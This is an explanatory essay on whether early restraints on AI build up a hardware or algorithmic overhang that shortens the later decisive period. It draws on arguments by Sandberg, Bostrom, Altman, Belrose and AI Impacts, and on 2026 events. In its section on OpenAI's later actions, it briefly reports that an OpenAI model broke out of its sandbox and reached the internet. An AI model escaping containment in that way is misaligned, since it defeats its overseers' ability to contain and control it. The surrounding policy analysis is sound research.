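# Does slowing AI early make the decisive period shorter later?

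## What an overhang is and how it could affect lock-in

An overhang is progress that AI developers could make quickly once a restraint on AI ends, because some inputs to AI kept improving while the restraint lasted. Suppose governments successfully enforce a five-year ban on any advance in AI capabilities. During the ban, chips keep getting faster and cheaper, and companies keep building data centres for other purposes. When the ban ends, a developer can train its next model with many times the computing power of its last one, and the new model is far stronger. Other developers follow within months. The ban has held back AI capabilities for five years, but the changes that follow may take less time than they would have without it.

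The squeeze matters most to people who worry about lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or holders of power become very hard to change for a very long time. For instance, a government with AI far stronger than anyone else's might never have to give up office, or rules about who may command such systems might become fixed before most countries have had a say in them. A lock-in window is the period in which people can still change an arrangement that may become permanent. Parliaments, courts and treaty negotiators don't work faster just because chips do. If a jump in progress shortens the window from two years to six months, they have a quarter of the time to find and correct a mistake. A shorter window doesn't necessarily make lock-in more likely, since it might follow years of useful preparation.

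### Compute, methods and the decisive period

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train AI models, run them and experiment on them. In practice it means chips, data centres and electricity. Training is the long calculation that turns data into a model, and inference is running the finished model, for customers or the developer's own staff. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of agreements to restrain AI, training, inference and experiments all draw on the same chips. A developer that cuts back on training therefore still has the chips, and can use them for something else or wait.

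The other main input is methods, often called algorithms. A better method produces a stronger model from the same chips, or an equally strong model from fewer chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) groups algorithms with data, code and research processes under "software" and notes that a developer can use a software advance almost immediately, whereas new hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration driven by AI itself, in which advances that would have taken years take months or less.

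Takeoff is the older word for the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The arguments of 2026 mostly concern a narrower stretch, the decisive period, which runs from AI that can automate AI research to AI that surpasses top experts in nearly everything. Here it starts at the Automated Coder, a milestone defined by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as AI that fully automates software engineering. Lock-in windows should cluster in the decisive period because the balance of power between people, states and AI systems could shift fastest then. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses the AI Futures Project's figure of 18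 months for a takeoff period that ends at the same point as the decisive period, if a leading developer goes at full speed, putting half its compute into making models more capable and 5 percent into safety.

### How the word changed its meaning

The idea of an overhang began as an argument about whether hardware or software holds AI back, and did not involve a pause. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, set out the argument, which came from a talk given jointly with Carl Shulman. If computing power is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its makers can afford, with little capacity left for more copies. If software is the obstacle, chips will keep improving long after they are powerful enough to run such an AI. By the time someone finds the right program, there will be enough hardware to run many copies of it, or to run it very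 fast. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and concluded that AI that came late would probably come abruptly, leaving societies little time to prepare. The post also raises the idea of deliberately slowing Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing power, but asks who would want to do that.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called the same thing a "computing overhang". In their version AIs copy themselves across the existing machines until they outnumber people, and perhaps think thousands or millions of times faster. Bostrom's book supplies a simple equation for what happens next:

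*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance, since a project can grow by orders of magnitude by buying machines. One participant in the reading group for *Superintelligence 6* asked why the project had not already bought the hardware if it was cheap and helpful. That is a fair objection to the original story, but it has much less force when a law keeps the machines idle.

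The definition of an overhang had settled by the time of *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. An overhang exists if there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when the software for them arrives. Otherwise, the first such system is expensive, and systems like it stay rare for a while. Training a model takes far more chips than running a copy of it, so the chips used for training can later run many copies. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had needed about 10,000 chips for training and could run on about eight. If so, the chips that trained it could run about 1,250 copies.

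Other uses of the word "overhang" developed at the same time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that abundant cheap hardware is a problem because it lets many actors into AI development, including small teams with low budgets. The essay considers having large, well-funded teams spend heavily on hardware, so that the first team to reach dangerous AI is at least visible and has money for safety.

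People then began using the word in arguments about policy. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published an essay on the company's plans, and *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces the passage that people still argue over. Altman thought the safest course was for human-level AI to come soon and take off slowly, partly because an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang". One reader objected that developers in 2023 were nowhere near the limits of the compute they could buy, so the overhang was surely large already. Another took Altman to mean that if everyone put off the work for ten years, chips would improve so much that a small cluster or even a laptop might be enough. The first reader replied that "ten years" could mean either ten years of steady work or ten years of nothing followed by a rush.

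Most people now use "overhang" to refer to the rush that could follow a restraint on AI. *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as the extent to which leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, which could be measured in orders of magnitude of training compute. Restraint is now what holds capabilities back, whereas in the 2010 usage it was missing software. The expected result has also changed, from many copies of one powerful AI to a sudden series of stronger models, though a long pause could produce both. The size of the jump would depend on catch-up, which is faster-than-normal progress after a restraint ends, back towards the path AI would otherwise have followed. AI Impacts describes two extremes, in which developers either return all the way to that path or resume at the old rate and stay behind it by the length of the pause,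 and places the truth somewhere between them.

### What can pile up

A hardware overhang, in the sense that matters for a pause, is a stock of chips and data centres that nobody is using to advance AI. It grows if factories keep producing chips while developers hold back. An algorithmic overhang is a set of better methods that nobody has yet applied at full scale. It can form without new chips if researchers have enough compute for small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow such work dramatically, which gives some reason to expect an algorithmic overhang.

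Better algorithms can matter as much as faster hardware. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry, cites an example from a 2010 report by a US presidential advisory council. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark production-planning problem. Hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. A single production-planning problem is weak evidence about AI, but it shows how a count of idle chips could miss most of a jump in performance.

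A deployment gap is the distance between the strongest models that exist and those the public can use. It opens when developers keep training models but stop releasing them. As the gap grows, people outside the companies become less familiar with what the strongest models can do. A sudden release could then look to them like a leap, even if the developer had progressed steadily. AI Impacts notes that developers who stop only deployment can still learn from training how to build stronger models. A rule against release may therefore barely change when the decisive period starts, while leaving everyone outside the companies less prepared for it.

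### When it starts, how long it lasts, how ready the world is

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating when the decisive period begins, how long it lasts, and how prepared the world is when it begins. A restraint can change any of these, but it won't necessarily improve all of them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without any restraint the Automated Coder arrives in January 2028 and the decisive period lasts 18 months. If a five-year ban begins before then, the period starts in 2033 and lasts only nine months, because developers now have far more compute. The ban gives people five more years before the period but shortens the period itself by nine months. Whether people are better off depends on what they did with the five years and on how much more valuable a month is once the decisive period has begun.

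If the halt instead falls inside the period, the Automated Coder still arrives in January 2028, and developers stop six months later for a year. The remaining work would have taken twelve months without the halt, but it takes nine because developers now have more chips. The whole period lasts 27 months instead of 18, even though the final advances come closer together than they would have with no halt. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion study to *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes the same pattern in general form, with a pause delaying the next milestone by its full length but the end of the period by less. The claim that a pause "shortens takeoff" can therefore be true of the steps that follow it but false of the period as a whole, so anyone who makes the claim ought to specify which they mean.

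Preparedness is the hardest of these to measure. It covers what researchers know about making AI safe, what laws and institutions exist, and how used people are to powerful systems. Extra years do not automatically increase it. AI Impacts suggests that safety researchers could get much of what they need from private access to new models, but that society at large mostly learns from widespread use. It also suggests that time is worth more "near the end", when there are stronger models to study and a clearer picture of what is coming. If that is right, a month in 2028 and a month in 2033 differ in value, so counting months is not enough to tell how much preparedness they add.

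### Why the question is live in 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signatories, 1,171 by its own count, included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. These tools were for use if a slowdown became necessary, and the signatories did not ask for an immediate one (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Altman, who in 2023 had wanted human-level AI to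 come soon, told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower capability gains, and within nine hours Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) also records the standard objection that a slowdown in the United States lets China catch up.

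Altman's change of tone is smaller than it looks. In the 2023 essay, he also expected that developers would need to slow down together "at critical junctures", and a person can consistently fear an early pause and favour a late one.

Pacing means deliberately slowing capability advances without stopping them, while a pause stops them for a limited time. *The Pacing of the Frontier* includes an analogy from Daniel Eth in which a pause is like braking a car, and pacing is like not bolting a rocket engine onto it, at least until someone can turn the engine off. Either could leave an overhang, because chips and methods may keep improving faster than developers put them to use.

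There are broadly four positions on what to do about that. Some people think, as Altman did in 2023, that early restraint leads to a later jump and shortens the dangerous period. Others think the jump would be small or might never come, and AI Impacts calls the blanket claim that slowing AI backfires in this way "far too strong". A third group would save restraint for the late stage, when there are models worth studying. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 but that extra time would be very useful now. A fourth group would restrain all inputs together, including chips, and plan in advance how to end the restraint.

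## The case that early restraint stores up a later jump

In 2023, Sam Altman gave other reasons besides spare compute for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI, which OpenAI describes as AI generally smarter than humans) early, with a slow takeoff. In the passage that *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces, he expects an early arrival to make it easier for developers to coordinate. He expects a slow takeoff to give researchers time to work out safety by experiment and everyone else time to adapt.

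The preference for gradual progress rests on the view that people learn to handle a technology through experience with it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems, so that people would encounter problems while the stakes were still low and lawmakers could write rules from experience. The company wanted to avoid situations in which developers have "one shot to get it right". A pause limits that learning to the models that existed when it began, and if a jump follows, people have to learn about several generations of models at once.

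Defenders of the argument usually concede that a late arrival with a slow takeoff would be better still, since it offers the same months of takeoff with extra years beforehand, but they don't expect to get it. In 2023 the few leading companies were all Western, most of their leaders took the danger seriously, and training runs were too big to hide. After another ten years there might be more companies in more countries, with less cautious managers and cheaper chips. This part of the argument does not depend on idle hardware, but it is weaker than the part that does. One reader of *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* objected that an early arrival only helps coordination if developers actually try to coordinate, and that the release of ChatGPT had sped up the race instead.

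### The argument in steps

Without the guesses about who will be in the race, the overhang argument has four premises.

1. While a restraint is in force, chips, methods or budgets keep growing.
2. The restraint eventually ends.
3. Developers can then put the unused improvements to work quickly.
4. A month spent close to dangerous capability is worth more than a month spent far from it.

The first three premises yield a jump. To show that the restraint did net harm, its critics also need the fourth, and they need the numbers to come out right. On preparedness alone, a restraint backfires if

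*months lost near the end × value of a late month > months gained earlier × value of an early month*

The hypothetical five-year ban in the previous section added 60 months before the decisive period and cut 9 months from it, so it would do harm only if a late month were worth more than 6.7 early ones. A six-month pause that shortened the decisive period by three months would do harm if a late month were worth more than two early ones. Nobody has measured how much a late month is worth relative to an early one, and disagreements about pauses are often about this ratio.

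There are decent reasons to put it well above one, besides researchers having stronger models to study. Governments tend to write rules only after they have seen a technology at work, and Bostrom (2026) assumes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that safety research goes fastest just after AGI-capable systems exist. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, AI safety researchers had nothing like a general-purpose system to study, so they relied mostly on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. Belrose (2023) argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that this work achieved very little and left the field with several misleading ideas.

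That period is an imperfect guide to a pause, because researchers in a pause would keep the models they already had. In 2023, Belrose worried that a pause would confine researchers to GPT-4 and weaker systems. A pause in late 2026 would leave them with models that can do much of the work of AI research and are far better to study.

### The pause that governments would really adopt

Belrose distinguishes the pause advocates would design from the one governments would pass. The governments' version would probably leave out some countries, and it would restrict the training of large models but not chip research, because games, science and ordinary business use the same chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued through a pause, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times after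 twenty, and developers could use all of it on the day the pause ended. Existing models would also get stronger during the pause, since cheaper computing lets a model try many answers, compare them and check its own work.

Belrose accepts that lifting the pause gradually would help but argues that the hardware legally available for training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. A ten-year pause stores up four doublings. If regulators release them over the next five years, during which chips double twice more, developers get six doublings in five years, or one every ten months instead of one every thirty. If regulators take twenty years, developers get one every twenty months. Regulators can make the jump milder by lifting the pause more slowly, but this makes the whole period of restraint much longer.

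Belrose doubts that anyone would manage such a careful exit. Countries outside the agreement would keep advancing, which would limit how long the restrictions could last. As those countries caught up, pressure would build to drop the restrictions all at once, perhaps in the middle of a culture war that had little to do with the state of safety research. Enforcement would also get harder each year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller.

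Belrose grants that some of these political forecasts are probably wrong, and they are also in tension with each other. If other countries keep advancing during a pause, much of the later jump in the pausing countries only brings them to a level of AI that already exists elsewhere. That could be dangerous for the balance of power, but it would not introduce unknown capabilities. A global pause could end in a jump to unknown capabilities, but no foreign rival would be forcing a hasty exit. Belrose also opposes a global pause, but on the ground that enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny, which is itself a form of lock-in.

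### A 32,000-fold jump

The largest estimate of an overhang comes from a reader's reply to *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay sceptical of the idea. The reader imagined a three-year pause on the largest training runs and multiplied three factors.

| Factor after three years | How the reader got it | What has to continue during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 64 times more hardware per dollar | Three generations of chips, each 4 times better than the last | A new generation every year, with the full gain each time |
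| 64 times better methods | Methods have improved at least as fast as hardware | Research on smaller models, including work by hobbyists |
| 8 times more spending | The largest budgets double every year | Growing willingness to pay for training runs that nobody may yet start |

The product is 64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768, or about 4.5 orders of magnitude. The reader noted that a factor of 64 is more than the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. On that scale, the first model after the pause would be at least two and a half generations ahead of the last model before it.

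The figure measures the size of a single step, not extra progress caused by the pause. At the same rates and with no pause, developers would have gained a factor of 32 each year (4 × 4 × 2) and reached the same place after three years. They would have gone further, because the reader estimated that spending had historically tripled each year but assumed it would only double during the pause. The complaint is that people would face all of this progress at once instead of in three yearly steps.

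Each factor also depends on the pause not affecting the rest of the industry. The hardware figure is the weakest. It comes from comparing how well two consumer graphics cards run models, then assuming three more gains of that size in three years. At Belrose's rate, a dollar buys only 2.3 times as much computing after three years, which cuts the total from about 32,800 to about 1,200. If budgets also stay flat, because few investors will set aside money for a forbidden project, the total falls to about 150. If the pause stops research on methods as well, it falls to 2.3. Estimates of the jump after a three-year pause can therefore differ by a factor of 14,000, depending on what people think continues during it.

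The essay's author answered that a pause would weaken demand for chips and research, so all the inputs would slow down. The first reader was unconvinced, because people also buy chips for games and for running existing models. Another participant thought the type of pause mattered most. If governments stopped AI research thoroughly, only hardware would improve much. Halting only the largest training runs would keep about 90 percent of the overhang, and this participant considered it the only kind of pause anyone could realistically get. Such a halt would also shrink the top companies' lead, since newcomers could catch up to their current knowledge during it, and more companies might then be competing after the pause than before.

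A large increase in compute still doesn't produce an equally large gain in ability. Belrose points out that a model's capabilities follow a power law in training compute, with sharply diminishing returns, and uses this as a reason to expect slow takeoff by default. The same diminishing returns reduce the jump after a pause, so it is better estimated from orders of magnitude of compute, or model generations, than from the raw multiple.

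### When dangerous AI fits on a home computer

Bostrom lists the overhang among the ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. The explosive advance after a pause could be riskier than steady progress, and the world would have missed its chance to get used to weaker systems. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models, or even superintelligence, on consumer hardware, and then nobody can govern AI.

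Inspectors could find the jump that worried Altman, because it would happen in a few large data centres, but they couldn't find the jump in this extreme case, which would happen in millions of homes. Suppose that a dangerous model needs a training run on 10,000 chips, the previous section's rough guess for GPT-4. At Belrose's rate of hardware improvement, the same run would fit on a single chip after about 33 years. If methods also improve fourfold a year, as the 32,000-fold calculation assumes, it would take about five and a half years. Hardware improvement alone is therefore a distant threat to enforcement, but freely published research on methods could be a near one, even if every large data centre obeyed the rules.

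Other items on Bostrom's list could make an overhang worse. Some parties to an international agreement might continue the work in secret, or a national security exemption might move it into the military. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A brief moratorium could also become permanent. The apparatus that enforces a pause could push the future toward totalitarianism, as Belrose also fears.

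Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, and some of them cannot occur together, since a permanent ban would never release its overhang. The list is better read as problems for the designers of a pause to prevent. Bostrom does not oppose every pause, and for many settings of his model he favours a short one late in development.

### The ramp-up condition

Altman's preference also requires powerful AI to arrive after AI spending has hit its ceiling, because only then can spending more now slow progress later.

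To explain why early restraint could store up a later jump, Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, divides AI development into two phases. During the ramp-up, the largest training runs grow because developers keep spending more on them and because each dollar buys more computing. The ramp-up ends once the leading developer is spending as much as it is willing to. After that, the runs grow mainly as fast as chips get cheaper, with a small addition from economic growth.

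To use invented numbers, suppose a developer spends $1 billion on its largest training run and would never spend more than $100 billion. If powerful AI requires a $100 billion run, the developer will have reached its limit by the time powerful AI appears, and can no longer multiply its compute quickly by spending more. But if powerful AI requires only a $5 billion run, the developer can still increase its spending twentyfold during the takeoff. In that case, spending faster beforehand would have brought the takeoff sooner without making it more gradual.

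Gloor concludes that an opponent of early limits on compute must either be confident that powerful AI won't arrive during the ramp-up, or accept that a ramp-up arrival would probably go very badly and argue that the gains in other scenarios outweigh this. Gloor considers the first position overconfident. Against the second, Gloor argues that slowing down too late is irreversible, whereas slowing down too early might turn out fine. The best reply is Bostrom's worry about a wasted pause, since an early pause could use up the political will for a later one.

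A simple model from the 2023 debate over pausing gives a similar answer. It adds up three inputs:

*capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)*

Takeoff starts when the combined total of inputs such as spending and software reaches a fixed level, and each input has a limited stock of improvements that developers gradually use up. A developer with a bigger budget reaches that level with fewer software improvements, which leaves more for AI systems to find quickly during takeoff. When developers in the model raised spending toward its ceiling three times faster before takeoff, the top speed of the takeoff rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year. The effect was much larger when the model also accounted for a cluster built for a huge training run later being able to run a huge number of AI researchers. In that version, the top speed rose from 24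 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. If spending had already reached its ceiling by the start of takeoff, investing earlier made no difference to the top speed.

Several of the model's settings are close to arbitrary, so only the direction of the results deserves weight. In the model, pausing research into methods while budgets and chips keep growing makes the later takeoff faster, as Belrose would expect. Limiting spending makes it slower, which is the opposite of what Altman's argument implies. One objection to the model restores part of Altman's case. As the chip industry grows, so do the money and chips that a developer could suddenly commit, and early spending uses up some of this room for a sudden increase before it gets bigger.

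The ceiling on spending is hard to estimate, but developers had not obviously reached it by 2026. OpenAI alone secured compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025, according to a later author's note on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*. If AI that can automate AI research is as close as the signatories of the July letter believe, it will probably arrive while budgets are still climbing. In that case the spending race since 2023 brought the decisive period forward and did little to slow it down.

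### What Altman and OpenAI did next

Those deals are also the main evidence cited by people who doubt that Altman ever meant the overhang argument seriously. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* contrasts the 2023 sentence about a smaller compute overhang with Altman's efforts to expand the supply of AI chips. Critics argue that someone who feared a surplus of compute would not work to enlarge it. A partial defence is that chips create an overhang only if they sit idle, and OpenAI intended to use them. But a larger stock of chips still makes any future restraint riskier, because more of them could sit idle.

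Altman now defends the purchases on other grounds. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) explains OpenAI's "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" by a belief in universal prosperity, which requires cheap and plentiful AI, without mentioning the overhang. He keeps the idea of learning from each generation of models, writing that society needs time to understand and absorb each new level of capability. He also anticipates periods in which developers will have to work with governments to solve serious safety problems before going further.

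Such a period seemed to arrive within months. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training after one of its models broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and reached the internet (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). That month, Altman told staff that the company was open to slowing the development of its most advanced systems (The News International, *Sam Altman says OpenAI open to slower AI development amid safety scrutiny*, 2026). He also said publicly that pacing would have drawbacks but would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026), and insisted that pacing does not mean stopping (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

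On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which commits to building smarter AI but calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. The proposed measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. In a short commentary of the same title, Downes (2026) reads the proposal as a fancy way of setting no limits. Altman said that the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grew, but also that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future.

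If the limits did bind, they would hold back models but not the supply of chips, which is how a hardware overhang forms. Raising the ceiling in many small steps would let developers use their new chips gradually, but keeping it fixed for years and then raising it sharply would produce the jump that Altman warned about in 2023. One advantage of measuring perplexity is that it falls whether a developer trains with more chips or with better methods, so switching from one to the other would not get around the limit. But it captures little of how much stronger a finished model becomes when it runs with more computing power. Cheaper chips could therefore keep making AI more capable even if every developer stayed under the ceiling.

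## The case that the jump would be small or would not come

A cap on training runs leads to a jump only if it ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if developers then get most of the way back to where they would have been. Zach Stein-Perlman set out these conditions for AI Impacts in *Cruxes for overhang*, and people who expect a small jump usually doubt at least one of them. Restraints that slow the spread of ideas or make compute more expensive carry little risk of a jump, because they hold AI back without leaving developers much in reserve.

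### Snapping back or starting again

Stein-Perlman has two simple models of progress after a pause, full catch-up and no catch-up. Full catch-up requires a hidden curve of progress that keeps rising while nobody trains bigger models. Suppose AI normally gains one generation a year and developers stop for three years. With full catch-up, AI would jump three generations when the pause ends. With no catch-up, progress would resume at its old rate without a jump, and AI would permanently stay three years behind where it would have been.

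The models also give different results for a developer that pauses alone. In one, the developer falls behind during the pause but then catches up fully. In the other, it can only resume at its old rate, so it loses three years of its lead. Critics of pauses often warn about both the jump and the lost lead, but the more a developer can catch up, the less of its lead it loses. The partial catch-up in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* falls between the two models.

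One way to choose between the models is to ask how good a model of GPT-4's size would have been if trained in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute matters most, and a developer that leaves a pause with more chips gets almost their full benefit. If it would have been much worse, most of the progress came from what people learned in between. Stein-Perlman also asks whether a developer could do a far larger training run just by spending more, or whether extra spending adds almost nothing once a run is much bigger than any before it. The truth is probably between these extremes too, and Stein-Perlman does not claim to know where.

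One reason to doubt that a large jump would follow a pause is that developers learn from each training run. A run of 10^28 calculations should go better if the developer did one of 10^27 the year before, because each new scale brings problems that didn't appear at the last one. After a long pause, a developer would have to skip the intermediate runs or take the time to do them.

Progress in AI also feeds further progress. Better models speed up research and bring in revenue that pays for the next model, and the promise of still better ones attracts investors. Talented people are more likely to join and stay with a developer that is advancing. Models or their users also generate useful data. A developer that pauses loses some of these benefits, so it resumes with less money, data and help than it would otherwise have had. Stein-Perlman mentions that frightening capabilities could turn the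 public or governments against AI, but expects the feedback to speed up progress on balance. This feedback makes full catch-up after a pause less realistic than the hidden curve implies.

Since 2023 this argument has become stronger but less reassuring. Models can now do much of the work of AI research, and each would have helped to build the next, so a developer that pauses now falls further behind where it would have been than it would have in 2023. But a developer can fail to catch up and still move dangerously fast. If it resumes with more chips and with models that can do research, it can run many more copies of those models at once. Even if it ended up years behind where it would have been without the pause, it might pass through the decisive period in nine months instead of eighteen, and the length of that period matters more for oversight than the lag does.

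### A pause weakens what feeds progress

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023, argues that a pause would directly delay AI and indirectly create an overhang. The indirect effect could be larger, but the burden of proof is on people who believe it is. Their case requires that most safety progress come from studying models close to superhuman ability, and that the rebound be so fast that researchers end up knowing less about safety, at the same level of capability, than they would have without a pause.

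The essay accepts the first of these for the sake of argument and disputes the second. It divides what developers need into hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure. The infrastructure includes software for running huge training jobs and enough very able people working on the same problem in one place. A pause reduces demand for all three. Companies invest less in chip design and factories, fund less research and hire fewer people, and fewer newcomers choose the field. Any of the three can become the bottleneck. If a developer has eight times as many chips after a pause but has lost its best engineers, it can't get eight times as much out of them.

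The 32,000-fold jump in the previous section depends on the opposite assumption. The essay concedes that slowing only one input while everything else continued at full speed could well end in a sharp spike, depending on the input. A cap on the largest training runs may be fairly close to slowing a single input.

Readers also doubted how quickly the inputs would weaken. One thought a pause would deter many people from joining the field only if it lasted five years or more and people everywhere expected it to continue. Chip companies have commitments that run for years, and robotics could create new demand for chips even if models stopped improving. If this is right, the weaker-inputs argument barely applies to a six-month pause, though a pause that short would store up little progress anyway. A fifteen-year ban would store up far more if the industry carried on as before, but the industry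 probably wouldn't. The jump might be largest after a pause of around two to four years, which is long enough for chips to improve several times but too short for many people to leave the field.

The essay also cites the 2023 chip shortage as evidence. Its author reasoned that if manufacturers expanded cautiously during a boom, they would be even more cautious after their largest customers stopped training. One reader drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that a shortage means more pent-up demand and a bigger spike later. Another reply attributed the shortage to physical limits on how fast anyone can build and to the market power of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. Because the shortage fits all of these accounts, it is weaker evidence than the essay suggests.

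### How fast developers could use up an overhang

Even a large overhang might cost little time. The same essay argues that an overhang does the most harm if developers use it up in much less time than the takeoff would normally have lasted. The loss can be written as

*months lost = normal length of takeoff − months needed to use up the overhang*

with a minimum of zero. Take the 18 months that the AI Futures Project expects for a takeoff at full speed. If developers need 18 months or more to work through the overhang, researchers lose no time with increasingly strong models. They lose six months if it takes a year, and fifteen if it takes three months. The essay's author expected a normal takeoff of perhaps a couple of years and thought developers were unlikely to use up a large overhang in much less, because many of the steps have to happen in order.

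Some of those steps are slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts a significant upgrade to a chip factory at about two years and the lead time for Hyperion, a very large data centre that Meta is building, at four to five. But these delays apply to things that haven't been built yet, while an overhang consists of chips and methods that already exist. A developer that spent the pause running models for customers could switch much of its data-centre capacity to training without waiting for a new building. It would still need time to do the training runs, find out what went wrong and try again, which would probably take months per generation. That would be enough to stretch out a jump of several generations but not a jump of one.

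The argument is also weaker if takeoff would have been slow. If takeoff would have taken ten years and the overhang shortens it to three, seven years are lost. The essay dismisses such a slow takeoff as implausible but acknowledges that it gives no argument for this.

Two of its other points are more convincing. A pause clearly gains time if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. And steady progress is safer than a jump only if people can tell where the danger starts. If a developer advances one step a year because it thinks step ten is dangerous, but the danger starts at step seven, it has three fewer years than it planned.

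### Bans that never quite end

Jeffrey Heninger doubts the first of Stein-Perlman's conditions, that the restraint ends suddenly. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023), he argues that governments rarely impose a ban, wait and then remove it completely. The people who won the ban are usually still around when it is due to expire, and now have the advantage of defending the existing rule. The industry that opposed them has less money and influence than before. Legislators also get more credit for new rules than for repeals.

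When a ban does end, the rules that replace it are often stricter than those before it. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and scientists complied. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with guidelines that still prohibited some experiments. Regulators have since relaxed some of the guidelines, but they remain stricter than the rules before 1974. An AI pause that ended this way would release its overhang slowly, if at all.

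Heninger also cites Zach Freitas-Groff's research on policies that voters decided by narrow margins in US state referendums. About 40 percent were still in force after a few decades, and the share stayed near that level for the rest of a century. That is impressive persistence, but about 60 percent were no longer in force. If an AI ban ended after twenty years, an overhang would have had twenty years to build up. If the ban never ended, there would be no jump, but Bostrom counts a permanent ban as a failure too.

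A slowdown could also end suddenly. Stein-Perlman lists several ways: a law might expire without renewal, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a "Sputnik moment", a sudden fright about a rival's progress. An agreement between rival states could end even faster if one of them withdrew. Heninger's evidence comes from domestic regulation, where the rule gives no competitor a decisive military advantage.

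The other half of Heninger's case is that a ban drives away money and talent. New technologies often make no profit and depend on investors' hopes, and even a temporary ban gives investors reason to doubt that the technology will be the next big thing. They can withdraw their money quickly and could return it quickly, but the workforce takes longer to rebuild because students choose other careers and experienced researchers change fields. This argument applies better to a young industry that depends on investors than to one with many paying customers, and better to an open-ended ban than to a pause with a date when everyone expects work to resume.

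### A search through other technologies

Heninger's main contribution was to look for overhangs in the history of other technologies, using several hundred graphs from two sources. The first was AI Impacts' own investigation of discontinuous progress, which has 21 case studies that track how good a technology was over time. The second was the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of which record the average cost of a product and how much of it companies made.

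Heninger looked for graphs that showed a clear upward trend, a halt, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. The halt also had to come from outside the technology, for instance from a war or a law, and the later growth had to come from inputs that had improved in the meantime. Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised. At the top of the post, Heninger summarises the result as "No".

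The land speed record came closest to showing a jump after a pause. Nobody broke the record between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress did not resume until 1963. Records then rose very quickly for two years, getting most of the way back to the 1920 to 1940 trend, before stalling again. The cause also fits a jump after a pause, because the Second World War turned industry to other work but also produced the jet engine. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service, and a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963.

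The one clear case of an outside halt followed by faster growth did involve an improved input, and one reader fairly asked why the summary was not "barely". But the jump came 18 years after the war ended, and it came in a sport where even the most expensive record-breaking cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. Heninger suspects that with more at stake, someone would have put a jet engine in a car earlier and progress would have been smoother. AI developers have far more money to spend and far more reason to hurry, so they might wait less after a restraint ends, which would make the jump sharper.

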